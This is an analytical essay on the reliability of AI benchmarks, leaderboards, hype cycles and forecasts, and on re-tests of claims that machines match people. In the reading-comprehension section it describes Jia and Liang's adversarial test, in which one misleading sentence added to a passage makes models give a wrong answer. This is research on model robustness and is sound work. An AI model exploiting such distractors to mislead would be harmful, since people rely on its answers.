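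The margin of error on each of those ratings was about 20 points either way. If a company submitted 27 identical models, the highest-scoring one would on average be rated about 20 points too high. Real versions differ, so part of the gain comes from finding a better one, which is legitimate as long as customers get that version. Meta advertised second place for an experimental version of Llama 4 but released a different version to the public, which later ranked 32nd.

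The site also gave companies training data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It hardly improved on other tasks.

Most of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and one of the Arena's founders said that the study contained inaccuracies. The experiment with identical models is still convincing, because it requires no assumption about anyone's motives. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers. This may be true, but Singh and colleagues did not test it in their experiments.

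Private selection removes an important safeguard of the common task method. In Wayne's contests a neutral body scored every entry, so a team could not hide a bad result. Today a developer usually launches a model with a table of scores from tests that it chose and mostly ran itself. The scores may all be correct, but readers can't tell how many versions, settings or benchmarks the developer tried before choosing which scores to publish.

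### How fast tests wear out

A benchmark is useful for comparison only while some systems fail parts of it. SQuAD appeared in June 2016, and programs passed its human score in 19 months. They passed the human score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks from 2018, in little more than a year, and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about 20 months. Each time, researchers responded by writing a more difficult test.

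*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) was meant to be the last academic test of its kind. It collected difficult questions from specialists in many subjects, each with a short answer that a program can check. The best score at the time was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

This is a large improvement in 22 months, but the two figures are not quite comparable. Fable 5.2 had tools, while the models of early 2025 answered without them. The starting score was also low by design, because Phan and colleagues tested every question on the leading models of the day and rejected those the models could answer. The scores show that a model can now answer about three-quarters of a set of questions that nearly every model failed to answer two years earlier. The rise from 8% in 2025 to 74% in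 2026 does not measure growth in the share of expert knowledge that AI has.

Phan and colleagues thought models might pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The exam's title was bound to attract more attention than their warning that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions but would not by itself show that a model could do research independently.

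### The case for trusting the trend

Any criticism of benchmarks has to account for how well they have worked. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says that they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Researchers reused public test sets for years, ignored textbook advice and chased small differences in scores, yet the methods that won were usually better outside the contest too. Speech recognition went from a few hundred words with pauses between them to ordinary dictation. Machine translation once produced phrases such as ALPAC's "maritime piglets", and millions of people now use it every day. Language models now write and correct working software, which no program could do when SQuAD was new. These products would not exist if scores had risen only because of tricks and leaked answers.

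A long rise in scores across many tests is good evidence that systems have become more capable, and a sceptic who dismisses it repeats Bar-Hillel's mistake about translation. It is weaker evidence about any particular use, and the less the tests resemble that use, the weaker it is.

In protein structure prediction, the two nearly coincided. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of the CASP contest have given teams the chemical sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold reached a median accuracy score of 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. Some headlines overstated this as well, since AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, not how it folds. But biologists soon used its predictions widely, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. CASP had kept the answers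 hidden, had neutral judges score the predictions, and tested the task biologists wanted done.

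## Counts of people, money and predictions: is there a cycle, and which way do forecasts err?

Benchmark scores can improve for years while funding and public interest rise and fall. The usual history of AI follows funding and interest, and it includes two winters, commonly dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993. Thomas Haigh looked for evidence of the first winter in membership records and found none.

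### The 1970s

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, has had a special interest group for AI since 1966. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that the group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978 it had 3,500, having grown about 23% a year through what should have been the worst of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by then one ACM member in eleven belonged to the AI group.

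Haigh also measures how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in Google's collection of English-language books. The phrase's frequency stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period the usual history calls a golden age, and then grew again through 1980.

Membership of a society measures interest, and joining one costs much less than running a laboratory. The group's own bulletin described American AI as a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and a diffuse set of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Membership could triple because people in other fields joined, even while the most visible sites were losing grants. Computing was also expanding fast. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, according to a later Communications of the ACM column by Haigh. At that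 pace the number of graduates multiplied by about 2.5 every five years, not far short of the AI group's 2.8. So some of the group's growth probably came from the expansion of computer science, although the ACM's own slow growth suggests that not every society benefited.

The leading laboratories did lose funding. The Pentagon's research agency had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, and after 1973 it attached more conditions to its money. It stopped funding a well-known robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. Haigh argues that the whole field remembers a winter because people from these places went on to give the keynote speeches and write the memoirs.

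Even insiders disagree about the 1970s. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared several histories and found that one, by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Nilsson thought the promise of applications had kept overall funding up. Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974, remembered "explosive growth" there, and disappointment only a few years later. Yearly totals of government and company spending would settle the matter. Haigh's two measures can't replace those totals, but they do rule out a general collapse. A few famous laboratories lost funding in the 1970s, as did British AI research after the Lighthill report, but the field kept gaining people.

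### The slump after 1986

The second winter is visible in every count. According to Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Attendance at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. By 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in books less than a third as often as at its peak. Haigh therefore argues that this winter lasted two decades, much longer than the usual six or seven years.

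Haigh is less sure that the winter was equally severe everywhere. The 1986 attendees included people buying and selling expert systems, and attendance later fell partly because the sellers stopped coming. Counts of the phrase miss work done under other names. Companies kept writing rule-based software but called it business logic, and IBM's successful speech recognition group had never described its work as AI. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. Grants did become scarcer, which hurt graduate students and young researchers most.

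Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, gives figures for more recent years in its data analysis *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026; roughly, "We studied 914 AI companies and came to see bubbles differently"). The analysis cites Stanford's AI Index, which put worldwide private investment in AI at $145.4 billion in 2021, $104.3 billion in 2023 and $344.7 billion in 2025. The largest annual fall since 2013 was 22%, in 2022.

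Individual fields were much less stable. In 14 of Huxiu's 84 year-on-year comparisons of funding by field, funding fell by more than half. Average investment in office automation over the two years after its 2021 peak was 86% below that peak. Self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Huxiu compares this to gamblers changing tables without leaving the casino. The comparison fits the period since 2013, but that period includes no general winter, so we can't tell from it whether one is still possible. Huxiu's figures also leave out most government money, which mattered a great deal in the 1970s and 1980s.

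### Whether technologies follow a hype cycle

Gartner, a research firm, has drawn the pattern of boom and disappointment as a curve since 1995. In this "hype cycle", a new technology attracts publicity and expectations climb to a peak. They then drop into a "trough of disillusionment" and recover as users learn what the technology is good for. Each year Gartner marks where it thinks dozens of technologies are on the curve.

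The model can therefore be tested, at least roughly. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's databases and found inconsistencies with what Gartner had reported. Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* reviewed the annual charts and concluded that the predictions had held up "not that well". The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended that analysis and found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence, from innovation to excitement to despondency to wide adoption. It also found that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough do not recover.

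Railways and the internet fit the curve well. Investors lost fortunes on both, but the track and cables they had paid for stayed in use. Cloud computing and solar power spread without a bust. Home 3D printers and carbon nanotubes went bust and have not recovered.

These estimates are uncertain because the positions on the curve are Gartner's opinions. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that it is hard to say much definitively with "vibe-based data". *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference abstract, calls the evidence mixed. It describes a simulation in which expectations follow a technology's perceived performance but media attention amplifies them. In early runs, expectations overshot. If real technologies behave this way, part of a slump in mood comes from the earlier exaggeration and would occur even if the technology kept improving.

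About four in five technologies do not complete the cycle of hype, crash and recovery, so the cycle is weak grounds for telling a hospital board that AI is bound to crash, or to recover after a crash.

### Early forecasts of human-level AI

The statistician I.J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, repeatedly forecast when a really useful artificial brain would arrive. In 1959 he guessed that it would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978, and in 1970 he predicted about 1994, give or take ten years. The expected wait grew from 16 years in 1962 to 24 in 1970.

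Good's forecasts were as bold as they sound, but Muehlhauser traced other famous forecasts to their original sources and found that retellings had often made them bolder. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face, because he was considering what would be economic as well as what would be possible. Marvin Minsky's best-known forecast, a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", comes from a 1970 article in Life magazine. Minsky denied having said it. The reporter also misnamed Alan Turing and described a robot doing things it could not do.

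A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what the field believed. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. Most early AI papers contain no forecast, and Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

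Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the first systematic study of such forecasts in 2012. Of the 257 predictions about AI they examined, 95 gave a usable date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. Experts' dates were much like non-experts', and predictions that had already failed were much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

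This suggests that the people making such forecasts had little information about the date. It is weaker evidence that forecasters are always too optimistic, because most of the predictions had not come due. The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in one version came from three sources: the first AI researchers, a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. The contractors who assembled the collection worked for an institute with close ties to those futurists.

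Only three of the 65 predictions date from between 1971 and 1992. The expert-systems boom came in the middle of that period, and Muehlhauser concludes that its hype was mostly about useful narrow products. The two waves of hype therefore involved different kinds of claim. Good and Minsky were wrong about when machines would match people's general abilities, whereas the expert-system companies misjudged what their software would cost to maintain.

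### Dated promises

Huxiu reports the largest recent count of promises about AI, which covers 239 public forecasts and commitments by researchers, businesspeople and governments. The count includes only those with an explicit target year, and the oldest is from 1958.

| Outcome by December 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Kept on time | 13 |
| Kept late | 5 |
| Partly kept | 17 |
| Not kept | 89 |

Huxiu gives the share kept on time as about 10%. The four outcomes add up to 124, and 13 out of 124 is 10.5%, so the percentage presumably leaves out 115 promises that have not come due. Self-driving was the most common subject, with 95 promises, six of which have been kept. Some of the other 89 may not be due yet.

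General Motors made a typical promise about self-driving in 2017, when it announced that it would have driverless taxi fleets in several cities in 2019. It began charging passengers in June 2022, in San Francisco only. Readers could class that promise as late, partly kept or, if they are strict, not kept. The compilers' results depend on many such decisions. The five promises they classed as late took between 1.8 and 3.7 times as long as promised. The chess forecast by Simon and Newell, Huxiu's opening example, took 39 years instead of ten, which is 3.9 times as long, so the compilers must not have classed it as late.

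The promises aren't independent either. Elon Musk made 78 of the 239 and kept five of them on time. A company that promises the same car every year for eight years adds eight entries to the list but has only one late project. The count is therefore a poor measure of what share of AI projects fail, though it gives customers a fair idea of what to expect from another such promise.

Huxiu also offers a rule of thumb that something promised in three years may well take ten or more. The rule is based on the 89 unkept promises, for which the time elapsed so far is typically 3.7 times the time promised. But that ratio rises every year a promise stays unkept, and it rises fastest for short promises. For a product promised in 2016 for 2018 and still undelivered in 2026, the ratio is five, whether the product will arrive in 2027 or never.

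Sellers' timetables are, unsurprisingly, optimistic. Huxiu points out that this optimism helps to raise money, since many projects with a realistic timetable would find no investors.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasting errors in the other direction get less attention, but some are better documented because organisers wrote down the questions in advance and scored every forecaster.

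MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released it in 2021, the best model solved 6.9% of the problems. They calculated that if accuracy kept improving with size at the rate seen then, a model would need about 10³⁵ adjustable weights to reach 40%. That is more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3, one of the largest models of the time, which had 1.75 × 10¹¹.

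That summer Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the benchmark's creators, paid for a forecasting contest on MATH and three other tests. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised at how optimistic they were. A year later he compared the forecasts with the results:

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best result by then |
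|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model with 540 billion weights, about three times as many as GPT-3. Google had trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. It wrote out its working and attempted each problem many times, and its most common answer was the one scored. The arithmetic behind the figure of 10³⁵ weights was correct, but it depended on the assumption that only size would change. Bar-Hillel had made the same assumption about translation when he judged the task by the methods he knew.

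The test in the last row of the table was the only one that measured how a program holds up when someone is trying to make it fail, which matters more to an assurance engineer than school mathematics does. It was also the only test on which progress was slower than forecast.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on long-term risks for subject experts and "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The superforecasters' typical answer was 2035, with a 2.3% chance of it happening by 2025, while the experts' was 2030, with an 8.6% chance by 2025. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. Across this question and three benchmarks, including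 MATH, the superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

Four questions about test scores are a small sample, and they are related, since a method that helps with one kind of mathematics problem tends to help with another. But the forecasters had no product to sell, and some had excellent records on other subjects. Knowing that AI had disappointed before may even have made their forecasts less accurate.

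Individual sceptics have done no better. In 1997, just after Deep Blue's win at chess, the astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. It happened 19 years later. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, said that no model trained on text alone, however large, would ever learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on one of his exams in January 2023 and bet that no AI would get an A on five out of six such exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same exam that March.

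These failures are also famous, and people who like AI repeat them for the same reason that people who dislike it repeat Simon's. The contest and the tournament are better evidence because their questions were fixed before anyone knew the answers.

The two kinds of error mostly concern different tasks. The promises that failed were mostly about products that had to work in streets or homes, and sellers made most of them. The forecasts that proved too low were mostly about test scores, or about questions that someone can type in and mark. Someone who doubted both the robotaxi timetables and the MATH forecasts in 2021 would have been right about the timetables and badly wrong about MATH. Forecasters on both sides seem to have underestimated the gap between performance on tests and performance in real work.

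### The argument from past failures

Many people respond to a new claim about AI with an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Most past claims about AI failed.
2. The claims we know about are a fair sample of past claims.
3. The new claim is similar to them in the ways that matter.
4. Therefore the new claim will probably fail, and we should discount it.

In the first premise, "failed" covers at least two kinds of forecast, those that came true late and those that have not come true so far. A machine became chess champion thirty years after Simon's deadline, and dictation software arrived decades after Licklider's. Lenat's forecast that Cyc would learn by reading has not come true. Huxiu counts five promises kept late and 89 not kept, but most of the 89 could still be kept late.

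Whether a technology is late or will never arrive matters more for some decisions than for others. A hospital choosing a program this year should treat the two cases alike, because in both the program doesn't do the job now. A medical school deciding how many radiologists to train over the next twenty years has to distinguish them. If it had dismissed every late technology as a failure, it would have planned for a world without machine translation or computer dictation.

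The second premise is the weakest. Suppose people made 1,000 bold claims and half of them came true. If historians wrote about one failure in ten and one success in a hundred, readers would see 50 failures and five successes, and would conclude that 91% of bold claims fail. Nobody knows the real proportions, but the 1972 survey shows this effect, since the cautious majority left no quotations. Huxiu's list has less of this problem because it includes promises that were kept. But it relies on people who publicly predict a year, and they are often trying to raise money.

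On the third premise, Haigh compared twentieth-century and present-day AI in a 2023 lecture. In both periods the hype was enormous, the research needed the fastest computers available, and the technology was only loosely connected to human thought. The differences are at least as large. Twentieth-century AI relied mostly on government money, applied rules that people had written, and rarely left the laboratory. Present-day AI relies on money from investors, learns from masses of data, and is used everywhere by large technology companies.

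Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, similarly compares AI today with the expert-systems boom. He estimates that companies invested about $1 billion in expert systems in 1985, against more than $252 billion in AI in 2024. Manufacturers then made specialised computers in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories, whereas some of the world's richest companies make them now. He also sees similarities, including that researchers again work overwhelmingly on one technique. At the main American AI conference, the number of papers with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025. He also recalls that a diagnostic program saved doctors little because diagnosis is a small part of their work, and that expert systems were unreliable at the edge of what they knew.

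The last two similarities matter for the argument, but the amounts of money do not. If a company claims that its chatbot can do a nurse's job because it passes the nursing exam, the failure of the similar claim about Watson and oncology is good evidence against it. The chatbot and Watson work quite differently inside, but both claims make the same mistaken step from the exam to the job. If the company claims only that the chatbot scored 90% on the exam, the cases of Simon, Cyc and robotaxis have almost no bearing on the claim, and an assessor can verify the score by checking the test.

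So the argument is strongest against forecasts and broad descriptions from people with something to sell, and weakest against measurements. It also justifies only trusting a claim less, not rejecting it. If one promise in ten has been kept on time, there is good reason to ask for evidence before relying on the next, but once good evidence arrives the history should count for very little. People who still dismissed machine translation in the 2010s because it had failed in the 1960s were ignoring output they could have read for themselves.

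### The market fall of autumn 2026

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and some commentators took this as the start of another winter. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI systems run on, lost 46% of its market value in seven weeks, according to Huxiu. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, December 2026).

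In a market fall, investors pay less for a share of future profits. In a funding winter, researchers and founders cannot get money. In a technical failure, systems do not do what their makers said they would. Each can happen without the others.

By the end of November the fall had not become a funding winter. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, in what Huxiu calls the largest stock-market flotation in history. Companies building the most advanced models had raised $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of the year, compared with $93.1 billion in all of 2025. The fall did not follow a technical failure either, as Anthropic reported its high score on Humanity's Last Exam that same month. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending,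 and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. The worry about returns could be partly technical, since a system that does well on tests but badly in offices will not earn much. But share prices also reflect interest rates, elections and what other investors are doing, and nobody can separate these influences by looking at the price.

A smaller fall two years earlier is a reason to be cautious about treating a drop in share prices as the start of a winter. In August 2024 shares in the Western companies driving AI had dropped 10% in about a month. The Economist observed that only 5.1% of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services, and reasonably said that there was no guarantee of success. The companies building the most advanced models then raised about three times as much in 2025 as in 2024.

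The other combinations have happened as well. XCON kept checking DEC's orders while the companies selling similar software went out of business. Funding for self-driving cars fell by about 85% between 2021 and 2023, but engineers who still had funding kept improving the cars. In the late 1980s, share prices, grants and the technology's reputation all fell within a few years of each other, which may be why people now expect them to move together.

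One can still cause another. Much of the money in the present boom comes from the largest technology companies and from debt, and Huxiu estimates that companies have issued more than $680 billion in AI-related bonds. If lenders lose confidence, laboratories could run short of money while their models are still improving. Senator lists three ways the boom might end. Only the first, disillusionment, involves a collapse in expectations, which causes research funding to fall too. In the second, people gradually learn what the technology is good for and use it as one component among others. In the third, which he calls explosion, expectations turn out to be justified.

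A market fall does not change how often an AI system makes mistakes, but it may affect who will be there to correct them. Character.ai, a chatbot company, filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, two years after Google paid about $2.7 billion for a licence to its technology and hired its founders. MYCIN's advice went out of date once its developers had moved on. A hospital that buys a program from a company that depends on investors' money should find out who would update it if the company closed.

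## Re-tests of claims that machines match people

Researchers who doubt that a program matches people can test it on new questions, compare it with different people, or show the judges more of its work. They re-tested several famous claims from the 2010s and early 2020s in these ways. Those programs are obsolete, but developers still make the same kinds of comparison and can still make the same mistakes.

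### New photographs for ImageNet

In 2015, Microsoft's network narrowly beat a human error rate of 5.1%. That rate comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which compared two people with GoogLeNet, that year's winning program. Both people had practised until they could recognise many of the 1,000 categories.

| | Photographs | Person's error rate | GoogLeNet's error rate on the same photographs |
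|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second person | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

GoogLeNet scored worse than the first person and much better than the second. Microsoft compared its system with the first person, whose score was harder to beat, but the system's lead was only two or three photographs in 1,500.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether programs would keep their scores on new photographs of the same kind. They took pictures from the same photo-sharing website and about the same years, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to filter them under the original instructions, and kept 10,000. They ran programs from a decade of research on the old and new tests. Every program did worse on the new one, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best program's first guess was right for 82.9% of the old photographs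 and 72.2% of the new ones. Under the contest's rule of five guesses, its accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

Chance could not explain the loss, because a sample of 10,000 photographs is accurate to about one point. The obvious suspect was overfitting: after years of tuning, the programs might have adapted to the particular photographs in the old test. In that case the newest programs, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less. In percentages, the pattern was roughly

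new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so a program that led its rival by ten points on the old photographs led by about eleven on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates.

The programs ranked in nearly the same order on the new test, so anyone who had used ImageNet to choose between two of them had probably chosen well. But an assurance claim depends on the figure itself, and anyone who had relied on the figure of 83% was wrong by more than ten points, even though the new test copied the old one as closely as its makers could manage.

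Some of the same researchers then tested people on both sets. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people in the categories and found that they were equally accurate on old and new photographs, so the new ones were harder only for programs. Only the newest programs, from 2020, equalled the best of the five people. On the 590 categories of objects (the rest are mostly animals), people still led the best program by 4 points on the old photographs and 10 on the new. Five people is a small sample, but it is better evidence than the single person behind the 2015 claim.

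The test's labels also had faults, which made programs look worse than they were. Roughly one photograph in five has more than one valid label, according to a count cited in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), so a program that answers "desk" for a picture of a laptop on a desk can be marked wrong. By 2022 programs made so few mistakes that researchers were examining them one by one and finding that many came from wrong or ambiguous labels. Programs did match people, but several years after Microsoft announced it.

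### Translations of whole articles

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that Microsoft's system translated news as well as professional translators. It defined parity as no statistically significant difference between judges' ratings of the machine and human translations. The judges were bilingual crowd workers who rated one sentence at a time.

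Two groups re-judged the same translations within months. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli and colleagues hired professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience to compare Microsoft's output with a professional's version, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole articles. The translators did not know which version was which. The researchers planted nonsense items to catch careless raters and discarded one rater's work as a result. They also discarded four people's ratings of sentences from articles those people had already read.

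When judging single sentences for accuracy of meaning, the translators preferred the machine's version 103 times and the human's 86 times, a difference that could easily be chance. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) also reports that when they judged the accuracy of whole articles, they preferred the human translation in 52% of 200 comparisons and the machine's in 37%, with ties in the other 11%. For the quality of the English, they preferred the human translation for both single sentences and whole articles.

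Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so a program that translates each sentence separately may write "he" in one and "she" in the next for the same person. The crowd workers judged one sentence at a time, so they could not have caught such errors however carefully they worked.

Toral and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, looked at who the judges were and where the texts came from. Professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and saw a wider gap between human and machine translations. Part of the Chinese test material had been translated from English for the test, and such text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. Läubli and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the 123 articles originally written in Chinese.

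So the claim held for the meaning of isolated sentences, but not for articles. Even the sentence-level result would have surprised ALPAC's committee. Language models, which can take in a whole article at once, have since replaced systems of that kind, so we can't use the 2018 result to judge how today's programs compare with professional translators. It is still a good reason for evaluators to show judges the whole document.

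### Reading comprehension and the bar exam

A study published a few months earlier should have prevented the headlines of January 2018 about machines that read better than people. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one misleading sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph. One paragraph was about the quarterback John Elway, who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question was which quarterback was 38 in that game. They added that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had worn number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A program that had answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean".

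On the altered paragraphs, the average score of 16 programs (with partial credit for overlapping words) fell from 75% to 36%. People's scores fell too, but only by about 13 points. The programs had evidently learned to pick out a sentence resembling the question, which is usually enough to find the answer in an ordinary Wikipedia paragraph.

The human score of 82.30% on SQuAD, which programs beat in 2018, largely measured how often people select exactly the same words. SQuAD's makers had collected several people's answers to each question, then scored one person's answer against the others. A reader who selected "in 1912" where the others had selected "1912" lost the point for an exact match.

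For GPT-4's bar exam result, the score mattered less than the crowd of test takers around it. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, traced the "top 10%" to figures for people who sat the exam in February. Many of them had failed the previous July and were trying again, and such candidates score well below the rest. He estimated where GPT-4's reported score would fall in other groups:

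| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th percentile | – |
| July test takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but criticised how the original researchers had graded the essays, so the essay figures are probably the least certain. A score of 298 would still have passed. But law firms employ people who passed, and GPT-4 was average overall and poor at writing compared with them. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times, and these percentiles are not a sound basis for judging its successors.

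### Choosing the people

Suppose five people score 90, 84, 78, 70 and 58 on a test of 100 questions, and a program scores 82. The program's makers can say it performs above human level because the people averaged 76, while a critic can say it performs below human level because the best person scored 90. If only the top two people do this work for a living, an employer who replaces them with the program will get more mistakes, because those two averaged 87.

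The comparison with the average is also less reliable than it looks. With only five people and such widely spread scores, the average for similar people can only be estimated as somewhere between about 60 and 92. The program's 82 is well inside that range, so a second group of five could easily average higher.

The same reversal occurred in a real contest. In summer 2025, a bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro entered the Metaculus Cup, a contest on a forecasting website. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it came 37th out of 551, in the top 7%, but most of the others had answered only some of the questions. Among the 51 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of them, it again came 37th, in the bottom third.

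The right comparison depends on the decision. The staff's average score is the relevant figure if the program would do work that ordinary staff do now, but if it would replace a second opinion from the hospital's best radiologist, the relevant figure is that radiologist's score. However, the top score among fifty people partly reflects luck, as would the highest rating among 27 identical models on Chatbot Arena. A careful evaluator therefore uses one set of questions to find the best people and another to measure them.

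Time, tools and pay affect how well people do in these comparisons. Läubli and colleagues paid translators an average of $188.75 to judge 55 articles and 120 sentences, about 33 cents a sentence. Crowd workers who earn a few cents per answer have a good reason to hurry, which makes them easier for a machine to beat. A program that can search the web should be compared with people who can search it too, unless people would have to do the task without it in practice. None of this is new or especially difficult, since the blind comparison of MYCIN with Stanford's doctors met most of these conditions in 1979.

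Many evaluators don't meet the conditions for a fair comparison between machines and people. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi et al., 2023) examined leaderboards for language understanding and found the human baseline in 23rd place on GLUE and in 21st and 30th place on two others, in one case almost 20 points behind the best program. People wrote the answer keys for these tests, so a 20-point gap may mean that the other people tested had poor instructions or little reason to try, or that the program learned the answer writers' habits from thousands of examples.

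An average score can also hide tasks on which people still do better than the machine. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that a Microsoft program had scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE against a human baseline of 89.8, but warned that it had not necessarily beaten people on every task in the set. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines for recent AI models and judged that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons. They propose a checklist of what to report about the people, much of which would take only a few extra lines in a paper.

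### Contaminated and broken coding tests

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of whether AI could do a programmer's work. Engineers screened its 500 tasks, each of which came from a real bug or request in a public software project. The AI received the description and the code from before the fix, and had to change the code so that it passed hidden tests. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9% and rising slowly.

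OpenAI, which had assembled the set, then stopped using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the remaining tasks were faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One hidden test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description didn't mention, so a correct repair that used another name failed. Another task described one fault, but its tests also covered two others.

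These percentages imply about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole set. A program that repaired every bug correctly might have scored only about 84%, barely more than the best program had already scored.

The second reason was contamination. The bugs and their repairs were on public websites, from which developers collect training material. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 rounds per task, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions. Google's model reproduced the details of one repair from the task's identification number alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests needed a setting that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from a later version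 of the software.

Broken tests lowered scores, and leaked answers raised them by an unknown amount. OpenAI found that exposure made success more likely but did not estimate how many points it added. OpenAI also competes on this benchmark and has an interest in which tests its rivals use. Its evidence is still fairly convincing, because some of the worst examples involve its own model and anyone can check the faulty tasks.

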